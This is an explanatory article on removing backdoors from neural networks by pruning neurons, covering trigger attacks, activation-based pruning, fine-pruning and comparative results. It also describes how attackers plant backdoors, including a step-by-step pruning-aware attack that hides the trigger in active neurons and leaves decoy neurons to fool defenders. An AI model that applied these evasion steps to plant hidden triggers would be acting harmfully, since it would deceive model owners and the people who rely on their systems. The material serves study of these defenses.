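# Pruning neurons to remove backdoors from trained neural networks

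## What a backdoor is and how pruning is meant to remove it

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can use it to make the network give an output of their choosing. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so people who don't know the trigger see nothing wrong. Pruning is one way to remove a backdoor. The defender looks for the neurons responsible for it and switches them off, ideally without harming anything else the network can do.

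The standard example of a backdoor comes from face recognition. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, trained a face recognizer that identified people wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as one person the attacker had chosen in advance, called the target label. Adding 57 doctored images to a training set of around 600,000 was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, later recreated the attack on a dataset of 1,283 people with 100 images each. They pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly selected people and changed the labels of those images to the target. The resulting network assigned every test image with the sunglasses to the target, but it also recognized 97.8% of ordinary test images correctly, so an owner who checked it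 on ordinary photographs would have no reason to reject it.

### How a backdoor gets in

The weakest attacker can only change the training data. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data-collection team who adds a few dozen images to the training set without knowing what kind of network will be trained on them. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

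An attacker who trains the network is much stronger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the design and the data to an outside company. The company returns the trained weights, and the user accepts them if accuracy on a private set of test examples reaches an agreed level. A malicious company could alter the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. In one demonstration, a yellow Post-it note stuck on a real stop sign caused a traffic-sign detector to label it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues also assume this stronger attacker, reasonably arguing that a defense should be tested against the harder case.

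The third route is a model downloaded from a public repository. Users often retrain such a model for a task of their own, which can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector of U.S. signs on clean images of Swedish ones. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. When the original detector had no backdoor, the trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

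### Neurons, channels and masks

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, forms weighted sums, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, $w_i$ contains the weights, $b_i$ contains constants called biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of one neuron. $\phi$ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a neuron can output exactly zero on some inputs. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is zero. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, also use the word for outputs close to zero. This looser definition is more practical because defenders work with averages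 over many images.

Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the result at each position. The map of results from one filter is a channel. Each position in the map is technically a neuron, but all of them share one filter, so researchers who prune count the whole channel as one neuron. According to Wu and Wang, ResNet-18, a common test network, has 4,810 neurons by that count and about 11 million weights. A few hundred images are a far better guide for choosing among thousands of neurons than among millions of weights.

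To prune a neuron is to set its weights or its output to zero. It is convenient to write this with a mask, a number $m_k$ that multiplies the weights of neuron $k$:

$$h_k = \phi(m_k w_k^{\top} h + b_k)$$

where $h$ stands for the outputs of the previous layer. A mask of 1 leaves the neuron as it was and a mask of 0 removes it. Some methods let the mask take any value in between while they search, and at the end cut the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. Wu and Wang leave the bias in place even for pruned neurons, to spare accuracy on clean data.

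Many networks apply batch normalization between the weighted sum and $\phi$. This step brings each channel's values to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a defender halves a neuron's weights and bias together, the normalization cancels the change, so Wu and Wang apply their masks to the scale and shift instead.

### Measuring the backdoor

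Two numbers describe a backdoored network before and after repair. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

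where $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added and $y$ is its true label. The condition after the bar leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class.

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes images of the target class because a network can give them the target label without having a backdoor. If the trigger is added to 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor still gives the target label to the 100 images of the target class. Including those images would produce a success rate of 10%, while excluding them gives 0 out of 900. If a pruned network still assigns 45 of the other 900 images to the target class, its ASR is 5%, but including the target-class images would raise the figure to 14.5%.

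Papers calculate the attack success rate (ASR) differently. Liu and colleagues include target-class images in their ASR for face recognition, which makes little difference with 1,283 classes. For traffic signs, where their attacker only wants some wrong answer, they report one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean images, which is not directly comparable with an ASR. Excluding target-class images makes sense only for an all-to-one attack, in which every triggered input has the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, such as the next digit up, so no input already belongs to its target class.

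### Why removing neurons might work

The case for pruning begins with the idea that networks have spare capacity. Liu and colleagues infer that a network must have had room for a second, secret task if it learned one without getting worse at its first. This fits earlier work on compression, which had found that many networks keep their accuracy after losing a large fraction of their neurons.

Besides spare capacity, pruning requires the backdoor and the normal task to use separate neurons, because removing shared neurons would damage both. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this separation when they averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector over clean images and then over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left the other neurons' activations unchanged. In a simpler network for handwritten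 digits, they found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer.

They also multiplied the input weights of the three groups of neurons by 100, which reduced the derived Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 30.8%. This is better evidence than the activation maps alone, because it shows that the neurons help cause the misbehavior. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons probably play some part in classifying clean signs too. Liu and colleagues found that backdoored face and speech recognizers also had neurons that were dormant without the trigger. They based fine-pruning on this pattern. The method removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, then briefly retrains the network.

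The attackers who produced all of these networks made no effort to hide the backdoor from someone inspecting neurons. The spare-capacity argument doesn't show that a backdoor must have its own neurons, and an attacker who controls training can encourage it to share neurons with the network's normal behavior.

### Trigger-activated change

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can measure directly how strongly each channel reacts to it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call the measure trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel $k$ in layer $l$ and a set of test images $\mathcal{D}$ it is

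$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2$$

where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output on image $x$ and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. In words, run each image through the network twice, once with the trigger and once without, take the size of the difference in the channel's output, and average over the images. In a ResNet-18 with a simple patch backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that some layers contained a few channels whose TAC stood far above the rest.

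A defender cannot compute TAC, because the formula contains $\delta$ and only the attacker knows the trigger. But TAC is useful as a reference for judging scores that don't need the trigger. Such a score is promising if it ranks the same channels highly. If a channel is dormant on clean images, its TAC is the average size of its response to triggered ones. But a channel can also have a high TAC while being active on clean images, and a defender who looks only for dormant neurons will miss it.

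### The attacks used in experiments

Tests of pruning repeatedly use seven attacks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies attacks by how the poisoned images are labeled. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images carry the attacker's target label regardless of what they show. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data finds no mislabeled images.

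- BadNets is the original dirty-label attack. It replaces a small patch of the image with a fixed pattern, such as a black-and-white square in one corner.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image, as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ for a pattern $k$ and a blend ratio $\alpha$. Their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise.
- Trojan starts from the network. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the attacker optimizes a trigger to excite certain chosen neurons and then retrains the network to complete the backdoor.
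- The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues poisons only images of the target class, and first distorts them slightly so that they are hard to classify. The network then has a reason to rely on the trigger. Without the distortion, even poisoning 25% of the class pushed success above 50% for only one class.
- SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced, adds a faint sinusoidal wave to target-class images and leaves the labels alone. The price is volume: in their digit experiments success dropped quickly when less than 20% of the class carried the signal.
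- The input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image is trained not to work on another.
- WaNet has no added pattern at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly and smoothly. People asked to tell altered images from originals were wrong 28% of the time, against less than 8% for each of four older attacks.

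### What the defender holds, and what the work consists of

Researchers usually assume that the defender has the network's weights and a small set of clean, labeled examples, called the defense data. In many experiments, this set contains 500 images, or 1% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Some defenders have only the weights and must use those to judge each neuron.

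A defender who trained the network on somebody else's data may still have the poisoned training set and can search it for examples that contain the trigger. Turner and colleagues hid 100 dirty-label examples among 50,000 images, then ranked all the images by how badly a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images did on them. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned examples. A defender who finds such examples has seen the trigger and can begin to estimate how neurons respond to it. Clean-label attacks are designed to defeat this kind of search.

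The steps are the same whatever the defender has to work with. The defender first gives every neuron a score, which is meant to be extreme for neurons that serve the backdoor. In language models, the defender may instead score attention heads, which mix information between positions in a text. The defender then decides how many of the worst-scoring neurons to prune, aiming for enough to disable the backdoor but not so many that the network's ordinary abilities suffer. Finally, the defender repairs the network, usually by retraining it briefly on the defense data to recover lost accuracy, though some methods skip this step.

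The last step is to test the pruned network. Clean accuracy is easy to measure with clean examples, but measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger. Researchers can report ASR because they planted the backdoors themselves. A defender in the field can track how clean accuracy falls as neurons are pruned, but has no similar measure of whether the backdoor has gone, or whether there was one, regardless of the score used to choose the neurons.

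## Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean data

The simplest way to score a neuron is to measure how active it is on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues prune the least active neurons first, because the trigger neurons they had seen were dormant on clean data. They call this the pruning defense and tested it without the retraining that fine-pruning adds.

### The procedure

The pruning defense has four steps:

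1. Run clean validation examples through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Prune the lowest-ranked neuron that remains and measure accuracy on the validation examples again.
4. Repeat step 3 until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

A channel's output is a map of values, so its average runs over positions as well as over examples:

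$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|\,P} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{p=1}^{P} h_{k,p}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of clean examples, $P$ is the number of positions in the map, and $h_{k,p}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ at position $p$ on example $x$. The average is a sensible measure of activity because ReLU never outputs a negative number. With a nonlinearity that outputs negative numbers, a neuron's large positive values on some images could cancel its large negative values on others, leaving an average close to zero.

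The method takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network, not train it. The defender needs labels only to check accuracy, since the scores don't use them.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer. They argue that later layers sparsely encode the features learned in earlier layers, so removing a neuron there affects the network's behavior more. In a sparse code, each input activates only a few neurons, so a feature such as a trigger is more likely to have its own dedicated neurons. The traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues is consistent with this. They found three groups of trigger neurons in its last convolutional layer, but no dedicated trigger filters like those in the first layer of their digit network. They suggest that the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at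 many sizes and angles.

Pruning only one layer also keeps the ranking valid throughout. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so removing one does not change the others' average activations. Pruning an early layer would change the averages in every later layer, and the defender would have to measure them again.

### An example with six neurons

Suppose the last convolutional layer has six channels, A to F, and the owner will accept losing up to 4 percentage points of clean accuracy. The numbers below are invented. Before pruning, clean accuracy is 95% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%.

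| Neuron pruned | Mean activation, clean inputs | Mean activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy after the cut | ASR after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95% | 99% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% | 99% |
| C | 0.02 | 2.10 | 95% | 61% |
| D | 0.05 | 1.60 | 94% | 2% |
| E | 0.90 | 0.85 | 82% | 2% |
| F | 1.40 | 1.30 | not pruned | not pruned |

Removing A and B changes nothing, because no input activates them. C and D barely activate on clean inputs but activate strongly on triggered ones. With C removed, D still produces the target label on 61% of triggered inputs, and the backdoor fails only when both are removed. Removing E lowers accuracy by 12 points, which exceeds the limit, so the defender restores E and stops. In total, pruning removes four of the six channels and lowers accuracy by one point.

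Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same sequence in real networks and described it as three phases. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, then neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and finally neurons that clean inputs activate. Clean accuracy begins to fall in the final phase, and pruning stops when accuracy reaches the limit.

Unused neurons and trigger neurons both have average activations close to zero on clean data, so the score does not guarantee that pruning removes the unused neurons first. The likely reason it does is that a trigger neuron responds slightly to clean images that resemble the trigger, while an unused neuron responds to nothing. This order has little effect on the result, as long as pruning removes both groups before the neurons that the network needs for clean inputs.

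### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoored networks. One was a face recognizer built on the DeepID network design, with sunglasses as the trigger.

The speech recognizer used AlexNet, an older image network, to identify spoken digits from pictures of their sound spectrum. Liu and colleagues added 300 recordings containing a particular noise pattern to its 3,000 clean training recordings. They labeled each added recording with the digit one higher than the one spoken, or with zero if the spoken digit was nine.

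For traffic signs, they used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them. They added a copy of each of the 6,889 training images, with a Post-it note on the sign and a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Task | Clean accuracy before pruning | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning to the 4-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99% | 77% | 13% |
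| Traffic signs | 85% | 98% | 35% |

The starting ASRs for faces and traffic signs are about a percentage point lower here than when Liu and colleagues introduce the attacks, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

They describe the pruned networks as immune to the backdoors, which is accurate for face recognition but overstated for the other two networks. In the speech recognizer, the noise pattern still produced the attacker's digit about one time in eight.

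The traffic-sign ASR is one minus the ratio of triggered to clean accuracy, so an ASR of 35% means that the pruned detector kept 65% of its clean accuracy when the Post-it was present. With clean accuracy near 81%, it classified roughly 53% of the triggered signs correctly, compared with under 2% before pruning. Even a perfect repair would not bring this ASR to zero. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on signs shown to an honestly trained detector, its accuracy fell from 90% to 82%, which is an ASR of 9% by the same formula. Pruning therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect on traffic signs but left a substantial part of it.

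In all three networks, the ASR stayed high until Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, and then it dropped sharply. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels, so cuts of that size would remove about 174 to 210 of them. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value when the ASR dropped. Pruning only half of the layer would not have harmed accuracy, but the backdoor would still have worked.

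### Stopping without seeing the backdoor

The defender can measure only clean accuracy, which stays flat while pruning removes unused neurons and the backdoor. Accuracy first drops when pruning reaches neurons that clean inputs need. The defender therefore has to keep pruning until accuracy drops, then infer that any trigger neurons are already gone because they are less active on clean data.

A long flat stretch in the accuracy curve is not evidence that the network had a backdoor, because a network without one also has spare capacity and would produce the same kind of curve. Pruning that network would reduce its accuracy by the same few points, even though there was no backdoor to remove.

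Later work still uses this reasoning to decide how much to prune. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares the inactivity score with other methods on models that take both images and text. It considers pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and uses the largest one that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of its starting level. Pruning as much as this limit allows makes sense when the defender can measure only accuracy. But the limit is based on how much performance the owner is willing to lose, without any information about where the backdoor is.

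Sometimes no limit removes the backdoor while keeping the classifier accurate. The attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) has little effect until the owner makes the network unlearn certain training examples. After that, the ASR stays high until pruning has removed a large number of neurons, and by then clean accuracy has dropped substantially.

### Neurons that only rare inputs need

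A neuron can have a low average because it responds weakly to every image or because it responds strongly to only a few. A channel that outputs 5 on one clean image in a hundred and zero on the others averages 0.05, the same as neuron D in the example. The defender would prune both at the same stage, although neuron D serves the backdoor and the channel may be essential for an unusual kind of image.

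The problem is worse with a small validation set. If a neuron responds to one clean image in a thousand, a random sample of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing none that activate it. The neuron's measured average activation would then be exactly zero.

Checking overall accuracy after each cut may not reveal the damage either. The face dataset has the same number of images for each of its 1,283 people, so a network that stopped recognizing one of them would lose less than 0.1 points of accuracy. A 4-point limit on the drop in accuracy would allow it to lose 51 people completely. Gu and colleagues report a milder case, caused by planting a backdoor rather than by pruning, in which average accuracy understated the harm to one class. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, their detector's average accuracy on clean signs was 2.9 points below that of a detector without the backdoor, while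 its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points lower.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose losses like these in a task with three classes and plenty of examples. But if the defender of the face recognizer had only 500 images, at least 783 of the 1,283 people would not appear in them, and the defender could not measure accuracy for those people.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the normal task

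Inactivity can expose a backdoor only if it has neurons of its own. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, examined this in ResNet-18 networks carrying six different backdoors, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet. For each filter they considered two quantities, both based on the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

- the change in loss on clean images when the filter is removed;
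- the change in loss on triggered images, counting the attacker's label as the correct one, when the filter is removed.

If removing a filter raises the loss on triggered images, the filter was helping the backdoor. Li and colleagues sorted filters into four kinds by how their removal affects the loss on clean and triggered images. Redundant filters have little effect on either loss, backdoor filters matter mainly for triggered images, and clean filters matter mainly for clean ones. These three kinds match the phases that Liu and colleagues described. Hybrid filters contribute to both tasks and fit none of the phases. Because they are active on clean inputs, pruning the least active filters first tends to leave them until late, and removing them weakens both the backdoor and the classifier.

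A backdoor can rely entirely on neurons that are also active on clean data. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes one in a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. The experimenters ranked the feed-forward neurons in all 12 blocks by activity on clean images and pruned the least active first. They reached their limit on accuracy loss after pruning 644 neurons, or 3.5% of the total. Clean accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 74.4%, but the neurons that detect the trigger were still in place. Under the same kind of limit, Liu and colleagues (2018) removed more than two-thirds of a layer, so their results don't reliably predict how many neurons another network can lose. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) also reports little success with pruning under a 4-point limit, in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses.

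Even when some of a backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean data, low activity is weak evidence that any particular neuron belongs to the backdoor. Neurons A and B in the example have the two lowest activity scores in the layer, so they rank ahead of C and D for pruning, yet their trigger-activated change (TAC) is zero, meaning the trigger has no effect on them. The activity score measures only how a neuron behaves without the trigger, while TAC compares its behavior with and without the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compared the neurons that several existing methods select with the neurons that have the highest TAC, and found that the two sets often agree poorly. Pruning by inactivity can still work despite many wrong choices if the network doesn't need the extra neurons,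 which is why it could succeed in 2018 by removing most of a layer.

Some attackers still put backdoors in neurons that stay inactive on clean data, as in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). The neurons used in that attack are natural candidates for pruning, but pruning may not remove them. An attacker who expects this defense has good reason to avoid inactive neurons. Liu and colleagues built such an attack themselves by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs already use.

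## The pruning-aware attack and fine-tuning after pruning

Liu and colleagues designed a pruning-aware attack, in which the attacker trains the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use and leaves the unused neurons in the network as decoys for the defender to prune. To counter this attack, they proposed fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then briefly retrains it.

### How the attacker builds the network

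The attacker prunes the network before the defender does:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Prune neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The attacker chooses how many.
3. Retrain the smaller network on data that includes triggered examples. If clean accuracy or the attack success rate (ASR) is too low, restore one pruned neuron and retrain, until both are high enough.
4. Restore the remaining pruned neurons with their old weights, and lower their biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

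The attacker needs step 4 because the user specified the network's design and would notice missing neurons. The attacker lowers the biases as a precaution, because step 3 may have changed the outputs of earlier layers enough to make a previously dormant neuron fire. With a lower bias, the neuron needs a larger weighted sum of its inputs before its output rises above zero.

The restored neurons act as decoys. The network learned the backdoor without them, so pruning them leaves the backdoor intact. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will remove the decoys before reaching neurons that the network uses for both clean and triggered inputs. Inspecting the decoys would not reveal much either. Apart from their lower biases, they keep their weights from honest training, and they would be dormant in an honestly trained network too.

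### How one neuron can serve both tasks

A ReLU neuron can output any number from zero upward, so later layers can respond to how strongly it fires, not just whether it fires. Suppose a neuron's output $h$ is about 1 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and the network gives the target label a score of $2h - 4$, while the best competing label always scores 3. The target label then loses on clean images, where it scores about $-2$, and wins on triggered images, where it scores about 6. The neuron's average activation on clean images is well above that of a dormant neuron, and small variations around 1 can still carry information for the normal task.

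A trigger can also work by suppressing a neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation $h$ is 2 on clean images and 0 on triggered ones, and the target label's score is $6 - 3h$. The score is then 0 on clean images and 6 on triggered ones. Pruning this neuron would fix $h$ at 0 on every image, so the network would give the target label to clean images as well.

Liu and colleagues suggest both mechanisms, but their experiments do not establish which one their networks used.

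### Results against pruning alone

In the face recognizer that Liu and colleagues built with the pruning-aware attack, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and the rest were active on both. The attack confined all activity to about 15% of the layer in the speech recognizer, or about 38 of 256 channels, and to about 3% in the traffic-sign detector.

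The attacker gave up little to achieve this. Before any defense, the pruning-aware attack had almost the same ASR as the ordinary attack on faces and speech, but a lower one on traffic signs (90% versus 99%). Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged, but they report a drop from 84.9% to 82.0% on traffic signs, which a user with a strict acceptance threshold might notice.

Pruning no longer worked on any of the three networks. In the face recognizer, clean accuracy fell first, and was already below 23% by the time the ASR came down. This is probably because telling 1,283 people apart takes much more information than recognizing one pair of sunglasses, so pruning harms the normal task sooner. In the speech recognizer, accuracy and ASR fell together. Reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic-sign detector, accuracy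 fell and the ASR stayed high. A defender who stopped pruning after losing 4 points of accuracy would still have a working backdoor in all three networks.

Backdoors can also end up in shared neurons unintentionally. Riaño and colleagues think their network learned the trigger with neurons that already handled clean inputs, which would explain why pruning lowered the ASR of their clean-label attack by at most 28 percentage points.

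### Why fine-tuning misses dormant neurons

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network, usually briefly and with small steps. Here the defender fine-tunes on clean data. This takes far more computation than pruning but far less than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet within an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days.

They expected fine-tuning alone to fail against ordinary backdoors because of how gradient descent updates weights. Let neuron $k$ have the weighted sum $z_k = w_k^{\top} h + b_k$ and the output $a_k = \max(0, z_k)$. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to its incoming weights, averaged over the clean examples $\mathcal{D}$, is

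$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial a_k}\; \mathbf{1}[z_k(x) > 0]\; h(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $\mathbf{1}[z_k(x) > 0]$ equals 1 if the neuron is active on $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the neuron is dormant on every clean example, every term in the sum is zero. The gradient for a weight leading out of the neuron is proportional to $a_k$, so it is zero too. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the neuron as the attacker made it, and the trigger can still activate it.

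The argument has exceptions. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that stop firing during ordinary training. Such neurons can still receive small gradients from regularization, an extra term in the loss that usually pulls weights toward zero. They can also start firing again if the boundary between their active and inactive inputs moves, for example because earlier layers have changed. But very few inactive neurons recovered in their ResNet-18.

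Fine-pruning is difficult for an attacker to evade. Pruning removes a backdoor that uses dormant neurons, and fine-tuning then repairs the lost accuracy. If the backdoor uses active neurons instead, pruning removes only the decoy neurons, but gradients from clean data reach the backdoor's weights during fine-tuning and change them. The defender should hold the pruned neurons at zero throughout fine-tuning, because training can otherwise rebuild them in some networks.

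The argument that fine-tuning removes a backdoor from active neurons is weaker than the argument that pruning removes one from dormant neurons. Fine-tuning on clean data adjusts the weights to reduce error on that data, and nothing in the data penalizes the network's response to the trigger. Fine-tuning will change the weights that carry the backdoor, but those changes may not disable it.

### The 2018 results

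Liu and colleagues tested both defenses on both attacks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Network | Defense | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 97.8% / 100% | 97.4% / 99.8% |
| Faces | Fine-tuning | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Spoken digits | None | 99.0% / 77.0% | 98.8% / 78.0% |
| Spoken digits | Fine-tuning | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 52.0% |
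| Spoken digits | Fine-pruning | 98.8% / 2.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | None | 84.9% / 99.1% | 82.0% / 89.9% |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.2% / 41.9% |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 87.3% / 28.8% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and raised it on traffic signs. It removed the backdoor from the face recognizer and almost removed it from the speech recognizer. On traffic signs, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 29% for the ordinary attack and 37% for the pruning-aware one. Liu and colleagues point out that the traffic-sign attacker succeeds if the detector gives any wrong answer, which makes the defender's job harder. After fine-pruning, the detectors classified only about 62% and 55% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones.

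The gradient argument explains these results only in part. Under that argument, fine-tuning alone should do badly against the ordinary attack and better against the pruning-aware one. The traffic-sign results fit this well. But fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary backdoor from the face recognizer, even though that backdoor had its own dormant neurons. In the speech recognizer, fine-tuning did worse against the pruning-aware attack, leaving an attack success rate of 52.0%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack.

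The speech results also conflict with the idea that pruning a pruning-aware network removes only decoys. If it did, fine-tuning would work about as well without pruning first, as Liu and colleagues say it does. But the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 52% without pruning and 0% with it. Pruning probably also removed some neurons that the backdoor needed, and fine-tuning then recovered the lost accuracy.

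### Is fine-pruning always the better choice?

Liu and colleagues compare the defenses by modeling attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which each side picks a strategy. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR. They give the payoff matrix for spoken digits, and the values for the other tasks can be calculated from the accuracy figures above.

| Network | Defender's strategy | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
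|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Spoken digits | Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Faces | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

For spoken digits, fine-tuning against the ordinary attack gives the defender 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555, and fine-pruning gives 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968. Against the pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning gives 0.468 and fine-pruning gives 0.986. Fine-pruning is better against both attacks, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker used. An attacker who knows the defender will use fine-pruning will choose the ordinary attack, because it leaves the defender with 0.968 instead of 0.986.

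The conclusion does not depend much on how the utility weighs accuracy against security. On spoken digits, compared with fine-tuning, fine-pruning reduces accuracy by 0.2 points and the ASR by at least 41 points. An owner would prefer fine-tuning only if they valued a point of clean accuracy about 200 times as highly as a point of reduction in ASR.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender should always use fine-pruning. This is true for spoken digits and traffic signs. For faces, fine-pruning and fine-tuning tie against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning is ahead by 0.001 against the pruning-aware attack. That difference is about 13 test images and may well be noise, but pruning added nothing in either case. Liu and colleagues also say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This is right for traffic signs, but for spoken digits the pruning-aware attack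 leaves the defender worse off.

Later experiments found much larger exceptions. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks on a small network, WRN-16-1, and gave the defenses 5% of the clean training data. The average ASR was 37% after fine-tuning and 67% after fine-pruning, with almost the same clean accuracy. For BadNets, the ASR was 17% after fine-tuning and nearly 100% after fine-pruning. Li and colleagues suspect that the last convolutional layer has too few neurons, so the clean task and the backdoor have to share them.

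In a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, fine-pruning came out ahead on average. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested ten attacks, again with 5% clean data, and report an average ASR of 39% after fine-tuning and 22% after fine-pruning. The averages hide big differences between attacks:

| Attack (PreAct-ResNet18) | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-pruning |
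|---|---|---|
| Blended | 82.2% | 8.3% |
| Input-aware | 65.9% | 11.0% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| SIG | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Trojan | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Clean-label | 10.8% | 78.7% |

Which of the two methods worked better against the Trojan attack depended on the network. Fine-pruning did better in WRN-16-1, with an ASR of 41% compared with 72% for the other method, but worse in PreAct-ResNet18. A defender does not know which attack was used, so these results give no general rule for choosing between the two.

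### Fine-tuning when the network already fits the data

Zhu and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs, or passes through the defense data, but the ASR fell only from 98% to 82%. They sorted the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by trigger-activated change (TAC) and compared their gradients from fine-tuning. The gradients were tiny for all the neurons, with no clear difference between neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger and neurons that did not.

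A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning on clean data produces only small updates to any of its weights. This explanation differs from the one Liu and colleagues gave. Dormancy would make the problem worse for particular neurons, but fine-tuning can fail without it. An attacker therefore gains some protection against fine-tuning just by returning a well-trained network.

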